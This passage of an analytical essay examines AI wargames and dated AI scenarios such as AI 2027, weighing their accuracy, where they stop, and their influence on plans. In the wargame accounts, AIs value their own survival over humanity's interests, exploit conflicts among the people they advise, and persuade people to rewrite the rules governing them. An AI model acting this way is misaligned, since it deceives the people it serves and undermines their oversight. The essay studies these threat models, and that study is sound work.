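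Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted. He admitted that a real superintelligence would come up with better plans than his.

Two other sessions show how much the outcome depends on the starting conditions. In one, a US government that took the danger unusually seriously led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the other, China's government was the worried and competent one, while everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer a US government that was already ahead, and it had little time to act because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

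In the session that the AIs won, persuasion was important to their success. Past a certain point, everyone with any power needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited conflicts between the people they advised. They also influenced people to rewrite the rules governing the AIs' behaviour. This resembles gradual disempowerment compressed into a few months. But the facilitator partly decides how persuasive AI is in a game, and a player in both sessions was unsure whether real systems would be as convincing.

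### Where the exercises end

The table compares the main exercises. Its last column covers changes in plans, policy or research that published accounts attribute to the exercise.

| Exercise | Participants | Crisis | Where it ends | Later change traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Usually four teams | Race between states and companies | Around the deployment of transformative AI | None found |
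| Two Moonshots | Six groups | China's AGI programme, then an American company's claim to have AGI | Just after the claim | None found |
| Robot Insurgency | 50 people in four groups | Cyberattack by rogue AI agents | About a week after the attack | None found |
| Viral Uplift | 119 people in ten groups | Pandemic from an AI-designed virus | During the pandemic and a weapons race | None found |
| RAND's economic games | Players in 26 games | Severe economic disruption | During a possible collapse | None found |
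| RAND's European exercises | Three groups of 15 to 20 officials | Criminal use of an AI model | After a less restricted rival appears | None found |
| CIGI workshop | About 30 people | Five futures, three with superintelligence | 2030 | None found |
| AI Futures Project's game | About a dozen per session | Rapid arrival of superintelligence | Around the arrival of superintelligence, once it is clear who has won | Ideas for *AI 2027* |

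Most of RAND's published exercises are deliberately set well short of the prediction wall. Players in the main series must assume that the crisis happens 12 to 18 months from now, in a world whose technology and politics are otherwise much like today's, which makes the games a form of nearcasting. Smith and colleagues chose the short time frame because AI is improving so quickly. They also expect the US government to react to one crisis after another rather than deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance.

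Both reasons suit RAND's audience. A former deputy secretary knows what a security meeting is like and can notice when a plan assumes powers the government doesn't have. Nobody has comparable experience of a world in which AI does most of the governing. The two-hour format also favours a familiar setting, because teaching players how people earned a living and who owned what in 2045 could take up the whole session.

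So the exercises are weak evidence that their designers can't imagine the later period, but a field that relied on them would still neglect that period. Gradual disempowerment is especially hard to fit into a crisis exercise because it could happen without any emergency that would prompt a meeting of the security council.

Each turn in a game about gradual disempowerment would need to cover several years. In every turn, an AI company could offer to run one more public service better and more cheaply than people do. In the last turn, the players would try to take one of those services back. They might find that no human still knew how to run it, or that voters no longer wanted humans to run it. The results would be less trustworthy than those of a security exercise, but players could at least learn which of their early decisions were hard to reverse.

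Such a game could be adapted from an existing one. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how the group adapted the AI Futures Project's game to the concerns of animal advocates. The organisers ran the original game once to learn how it worked, then wrote and ran a new scenario about animal welfare, and made further changes before a session in Warsaw. The final version lasted three hours and had four rounds, with players representing governments, AI companies, meat producers, funders and campaigners. The organisers chose players who might influence the movement's direction, which would also make sense for a game about the later period.

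AI companies seem to be interested in nearer dangers. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that leading companies are running their own wargames, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products. Another game, The Endgame, had about 40 players and three rounds, and its designer planned to present it to AI executives at a conference. An attendee at an early preview wrote in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* that the concept was very interesting but the game was underdeveloped, partly because its audience had so little time.

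### Did anyone change their plans?

The best-documented effect of an AI wargame is on its organisers. In Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Kokotajlo says that he and his colleagues paused work on *AI 2027* when they reached "the really crazy parts" and played wargames to get ideas for what could happen next.

In one game, someone suggested using very capable AI to invent a reliable lie detector. Kokotajlo's team had not thought of this, and it changed the whole game. The United States and China could enforce a treaty by asking each other's leaders every day whether anyone was cheating. The president also used the lie detector to test officials' loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a countercoup.

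This is a good example of a game helping people think about a period they found hard to imagine. The writers already knew a lot about AI and had worked on the scenario for months, but other players gave them an idea whose large consequences they could then reason through. However, this account is one organiser's recollection, and the game can't show that such a lie detector is possible. The team also wrote the final scenario from scratch, so it isn't clear how much of the published version came from the games.

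*AI 2040*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, describes a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. It also lists tabletop exercises among its influences, along with conversations with experts and policymakers and direct experience at OpenAI, so readers can't tell which parts of the plan would have been different without the exercises.

There is less evidence about ordinary players. According to the title of Adler's article, the simulation changed how he thinks about AI risk, but a changed opinion doesn't necessarily lead to different work. At the end of a RAND exercise, the facilitator asks players to reconsider what they recommended in the first turn. Their answers show what they learned about the imaginary crisis in the previous hour, but not what they did after returning to their jobs.

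The exercises could still have had an effect, such as a participant changing a policy at their ministry, without any public record of the connection. Officials seldom say where they got an idea, and they may not remember. The Ottawa workshop also followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

Smith and colleagues may run Robot Insurgency again with players who have a capability that earlier groups lacked, such as a quick way to identify the attacker. If those groups respond much better, the capability is probably worth having. For a fair comparison, RAND would need to assign groups at random to play with or without the capability and keep the rest of the script the same. It made small changes between the first four runs. This would test which capabilities help in a crisis, but not whether playing the game changes anyone's plans.

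### A before-and-after study

Testing whether a wargame affects the balance of AI safety research would require following researchers and funders long enough to see what they work on or fund. It would also require a control group, because AI changes so quickly that people's plans may shift within a few months even without a wargame.

The organisers could recruit safety researchers and grant-makers in groups of twelve and randomly assign half the groups to play a wargame set in the later period. The other groups would spend the same time reading and discussing the same background material, without roles or turns. Any difference between the two sets of groups would then be due to the game, not to the information or the day away from work. Letting the control groups play the game after the study would make them easier to recruit.

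Before the session, everyone would list their current projects, estimate how much time they spend on each, and divide an imaginary grant budget, as in the scenario-writing experiment suggested earlier. They would divide the budget again a week, six months and a year after the session. At six months and a year, the organisers would also collect evidence of real changes, such as new projects, grant applications and grants awarded. People who didn't know which group each participant had been in would classify this work as early-period or later-period.

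The effect of the game is the change among players minus the change in the control groups. Suppose players spend 6 per cent of their time on later-period problems before the game and 15 per cent one year later, while the control groups go from 6 to 11 per cent. Five of the players' nine added percentage points would probably have happened anyway, and the game accounts for the other four. Someone who surveyed only the players would attribute all nine points to the game.

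The study would need more people than one might expect, because players in the same game influence one another. One persuasive person could change the minds of the other eleven. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of participants by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the size of each group and *r* measures how similar its members' answers are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers' to 1 for identical. With groups of twelve and a modest *r* of 0.1, the divisor is 2.1, so each group provides about as much information as six independent people. By the usual standards, detecting a medium-sized effect takes about 64 independent people on each side. That means about 12 groups on each side, or 288 people in all.

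The number of sessions is manageable, since RAND ran 52 exercises in about a year, but finding the participants would be harder. The study would need about a quarter as many people as the roughly 1,100 who worked at AI safety organisations in 2025. A much smaller study could reliably detect only a very large effect. The organisers could include students on research fellowships, who have not yet settled on a topic and may be easier to influence.

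A large shift towards the later period might not be an improvement. A good game might persuade one researcher to start measuring how much influence people still have over their governments, and another to abandon a detailed plan for dividing up the galaxies. Reviewers should therefore grade participants' reasons for each change, as in the scenario-writing experiment, and judge whether the new work had to start now.

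For government exercises, RAND could begin more cheaply by sending players a short questionnaire before they play and again six months later, and sending the same questions at the same times to people still waiting for a place. It could also check what has happened to its own recommendations. The Robot Insurgency report, published in October 2025, lists seven main capabilities and five plans that players wanted the United States to have. More than a year later, someone could check how many of them exist, and whether agencies that sent players have made more progress than those that didn't.

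## How accurate have written AI scenarios been, and where do they stop?

Dated scenarios come closest to a direct test of the prediction wall, because anyone can check their claims once the dates have passed. Undated accounts of the later period, such as *Gradual Disempowerment*, can't be checked this way. Where a scenario ends may also show how far ahead its writer could predict.

### What Kokotajlo expected in 2021

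Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it one year at a time and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. The table scores six of its more specific claims.

| Claim | Date in the story | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots | 2026 | Nearly a billion people use ChatGPT alone | Hit |
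| Developers improve models by letting them run longer before answering | 2025 | Reasoning models did this from late 2024 | Hit |
| The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | The US restricted exports in late 2022 | Came two years early |
| AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | It did so in late 2022 | Came about three years early |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into a few ideological territories | 2026 | The expected surge in propaganda did not come | Miss |
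| Kamala Harris wins the presidency | 2024 | Donald Trump won | Miss |

The dates for chips and Diplomacy, and the verdict on propaganda, come from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In it, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing those exceptions. Alexander isn't a neutral judge, since he helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario. The ChatGPT figure comes from Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI.

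In the story, the methods used to master Diplomacy, a game in which players negotiate and betray one another, also made useful AI assistants possible a year later. In reality, AI mastered the game early, in a way Kokotajlo later called less generalisable than he had expected, and assistants were developed by a different route. He predicted both events but was wrong about what would make assistants possible. That kind of error matters little in a story that stops in 2026, but it would matter more in one that continued for decades.

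Both clear misses concern politics, while most of the hits concern technology. Six claims picked from a long story can't establish a pattern, but if this one held, it would be a problem for anyone writing about the later period, where the hardest questions are about politics and daily life. The hits are also hard to judge. Kokotajlo knew of no equally detailed and clearly more plausible forecast from the time, and he challenged critics to produce one of their own from 2021. Without other forecasts to compare, we can't tell how much any well-informed person would have got right.

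In a comment after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo explained why he had stopped at 2026. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI took over, and he found that part "difficult and confusing" to write. He wanted to get the rest online first and never returned to the draft.

This is unusually direct support for the imagination explanation. A safety researcher wrote up to the point where humans lose control but could not finish the next chapter. He predicted takeover in 2027 and a singularity by about 2029, but he lacked a believable sequence of events to connect them.

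Stopping there also misled readers. Kokotajlo noticed that people who thought transformative AI was more than twenty years away found his story plausible. They had not realised that the abilities it gave AI in 2026 implied an upheaval very soon afterwards.

Kokotajlo mentioned that the singularity might bring Dyson swarms, vast fleets of solar collectors around the sun, and one reader put the chance of this within eight years at practically zero. Kokotajlo replied that, as he recalled, a published paper had estimated that dismantling Mercury would take about thirty years if the mining equipment doubled in quantity every five years. If it doubled every six months, he calculated, the job might take three years. The reader admitted to having underestimated the technology. They then argued about whether the paper's energy figures broke the laws of thermodynamics, and one of the paper's authors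 joined in. So people can argue in detail about the years after superintelligence, at least when physics sets the limits, but it sets far fewer limits on how people would live.

### *AI 2027*, twenty months on

Kokotajlo's second attempt, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025 and explicitly aims to predict accurately. He and his four co-writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent in 2027. The writers considered 2027 the most likely year for this, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

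*Checking in on AI-2027*, the first outside assessment, found in autumn 2025 that events were only about a month behind the scenario. The AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), was harsher. It compared how fast each measure was moving with the pace in the scenario. The scenario has a company worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace. On a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario has a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025, while the best model managed 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

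Overall, the writers put progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They averaged by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

The claims for 2026 are a harder test because they look further ahead.

| Claim for 2026 | Evidence so far | Result |
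|---|---|---|
| AI automates much of programming early in the year | Coding agents spread rapidly | Hit |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on one index, which may understate the gap | Hit |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | AI makes overall progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast | Hit, probably early |
| The leading company has revenue of $55 billion a year | OpenAI has about $50 billion | Close |
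| The leading company is worth $2.5 trillion | Anthropic is worth about $2.2 trillion | Close |
| China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-year | No sign of it by August | Miss |
| The public pays much more attention to AI | The survey the writers chose showed no change | Miss on that measure |
| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal staff | Hard to score, because the standard doesn't mention AI agents | Probably a miss |
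| China has about 12 per cent of computing power | No reliable figure | Cannot be scored |

Most of these verdicts come from the writers' own *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) also credits the story with predicting the rise of coding agents. The information on OpenAI's revenue comes from Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, and the later rise in its shares implies a value of about $2.2 trillion by 4 December.

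Other claims are too vague to score. In the story, AI systems in 2025 "function more like employees", a description that a supporter and a sceptic could each interpret in their own favour.

Until November, the usual verdict was that the story had the right events but ran too fast. The August update put reality at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then put reality five months ahead of the story, based on the 1.7-fold speed-up in the table. Lifland and colleagues calculated that speed-up from METR's estimates that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. They all now expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

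Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November. The older scenario had therefore done better than the newer and more careful model. But this comparison relies heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

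Scoring by pace also assumes that events are following the course the story describes. A story about a takeover in 2027 could score 70 per cent for years without a takeover ever happening. Every claim that can be checked so far is about the world before superintelligence, with its companies, chips and programmers, so even a perfect record on those claims would be very weak evidence about the endings.

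### Scenarios that don't try to predict

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five scenarios for policymakers, each with two endings. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts them mainly by whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one developer or several control the resulting AI.

The team began with 25 uncertainties and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether at least 20 countries sign a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded sets that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest by similarity, and asked outside experts for comments.

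CFG dropped some sets of answers for practical reasons. It considered it plausible that people could freely download very powerful models without misusing them on a large scale, but left this out because misuse gives officials more to think about. We therefore can't infer how likely something is to go wrong from the share of scenarios in which it does.

To keep the nine questions independent, the team also set aside uncertainties that mostly follow from others. It set aside job losses because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and the possibility that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence because that would probably follow from superintelligence. This rule is sensible for building scenarios, but most of what makes the later period different results from earlier events. Planners who apply the rule can therefore leave the later period out of their main questions without failing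 to imagine it or deciding that it matters less.

In one of the five scenarios, Plateau, developers run short of good data and investors, and progress levels off by late 2026. That did not happen. CFG never claimed Plateau was likely, so this isn't a failed prediction, but it is useful to know because an official who tested a policy against all five scenarios can now give less weight to how it would do in Plateau.

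Barak's essay on Windows on Theory is more like a premortem. He supposes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and asks how it happened. His answers include catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI, a few people seizing power, and authoritarian countries gaining the advantage.

Barak argues for considering all of these failures together because a measure against one can make another more likely. Keeping the best models from the public would make it harder for terrorists to use them, but it would also give a few officials and companies a great advantage over everyone else. AI systems that exposed a would-be dictator's plans might help prevent a coup, but they would need more freedom to act on their own judgement than Barak thinks they should have. A pause in development could let safety research catch up. It could also protect today's leading companies from competition, much as the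 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested a bomb.

He guesses that a disaster would most likely be a "hot mess" with no single cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and data centre construction slows. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government stops companies from releasing new models. Development continues in secret, China begins its own secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first because it believes its lead won't last. Stopping the releases is an understandable response to the attack, and someone who planned only for terrorism would count it as a success, but it helps to start the secret race.

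This is a good argument for testing a policy against several scenarios, though Barak's all belong mostly to the early period. He chose to concentrate on the next five to ten years because, he says, uncertainty about AI grows exponentially with time. Shah and colleagues made similarly deliberate choices in Google DeepMind's safety plan.

### Where the stories end

| Scenario | Where it ends | Before superintelligence | After superintelligence |
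|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like* | 2026 | Five years, one at a time | Nothing published |
| *AI 2027* | Around 2030 | Mid-2025 to 2027, a few months at a time | Two endings, covering two or three years |
| CFG's Plateau | 2029 | About four years | It never arrives |
| Barak's essay | About 2030, or up to 2040 | Sketches of several failures | Almost nothing |
| *AI 2040* | 2040 | More than a decade, including a transformed economy | It arrives at the end |

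Of these, only *AI 2027* spends much time on a world that contains superintelligence, and it decides that world's outcome quickly. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) describes the two possible outcomes as utopia or total annihilation by 2030. The darker ending predicts in its last line a glorious future for Earth-born civilisation, "but not with us" (quoted in Cityview, 2025). In that ending, humans are gone and machines spread into space.

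A reader on LessWrong complained that *AI 2027* dwells on the period just before superintelligence, when one AI designs the next, and then jumps to one of two stock futures, in which people either live much as before among robots and abundance or disappear while AI conquers the universe. The complaint is fair about the later period, because an ending in which everyone dies needs no account of later politics, and one in which life goes on comfortably can leave the politics vague.

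The main exception is the same team's next scenario, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that the aim was to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that, even with the slowdown, only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. World output grows about 200-fold during that decade, doubling roughly every sixteen months. A "Citizen's Dividend" shares the gains, so the average person's real wealth also grows about 200-fold. Much of this happens in the later period, which shows that people can write a detailed, dated story about it if they set out to.

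The scenario may be less convincing about politics than about growth. One reader, who otherwise admired it, pointed out that it seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. The reader also thought it had overlooked the possibility that the US government would take over the AI companies. The scenario is detailed enough to attract specific objections like these, unlike a two-paragraph utopia.

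### Have the scenarios changed anyone's plans?

These scenarios have been widely read, but no law or company plan appears to have come directly from any of them. *AI 2027* reached millions of readers, including US Vice President JD Vance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that much of it would probably come true, and worried that governments played such a small part in it. Its writers also invited Anthropic and OpenAI to publish even ten pages on what success would look like.

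The traceable effects are smaller. CFG names *What 2026 looks like* as an inspiration and says the story suggested factors to track, such as the supply of computing power. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research links to the story, but this doesn't show that it influenced the funder's choice of topics. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey that helps track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in abilities and then to danger.

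The clearest effect is on the writers' own organisation. A list of the AI Futures Project's posts shows that one of its members testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and that the group has published several proposals for slowing AI development since August. Its fame after *AI 2027* presumably helped it get heard. But the proposals are recent, and the group may have reached the same views without writing the scenario first.

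### Could scenario writing cause the tilt?

A gripping story about the next two years might draw researchers towards that period. The AI Futures Project's posts fit this idea. Judging by their titles, about eight of the 25 posts it listed between May 2025 and mid-November 2026 are about how fast AI is progressing or will progress. Perhaps three, including *AI 2040* and its follow-up, are largely about a world with superhuman AI.

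That isn't necessarily a bias. If AI could replace human researchers next year, as Lifland and colleagues now expect, it is reasonable to focus mostly on what happens before then. *AI 2027* can at most have reinforced a tilt that already existed in the field as a whole. Delaney and colleagues found no papers from the leading companies on how multiple AI systems interact, and the work they counted was from before August 2024, eight months before the story appeared.

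Some critics think these stories distract people in the opposite direction, away from present problems. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, the neuroscientist Gary Marcus has dismissed Kokotajlo's darker scenarios as speculative fiction, and argues that tales of doom draw attention away from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Each complaint could be true of different readers. A privacy researcher might turn to superintelligence after reading *AI 2027*, while someone who had planned to study the economy of the 2040s might switch to next year's models. Nobody seems to have asked readers what work they dropped after reading these scenarios.

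The way people write scenarios may matter more than how vivid they are. A writer who starts from the present reaches the later period last, if at all. *AI 2040* took up most of its team's time for a year, and the announcement of its completion included a complaint about how long such "megaprojects" take. A writer with less time could skip the early period by starting from the world that *AI 2040* describes for 2035.
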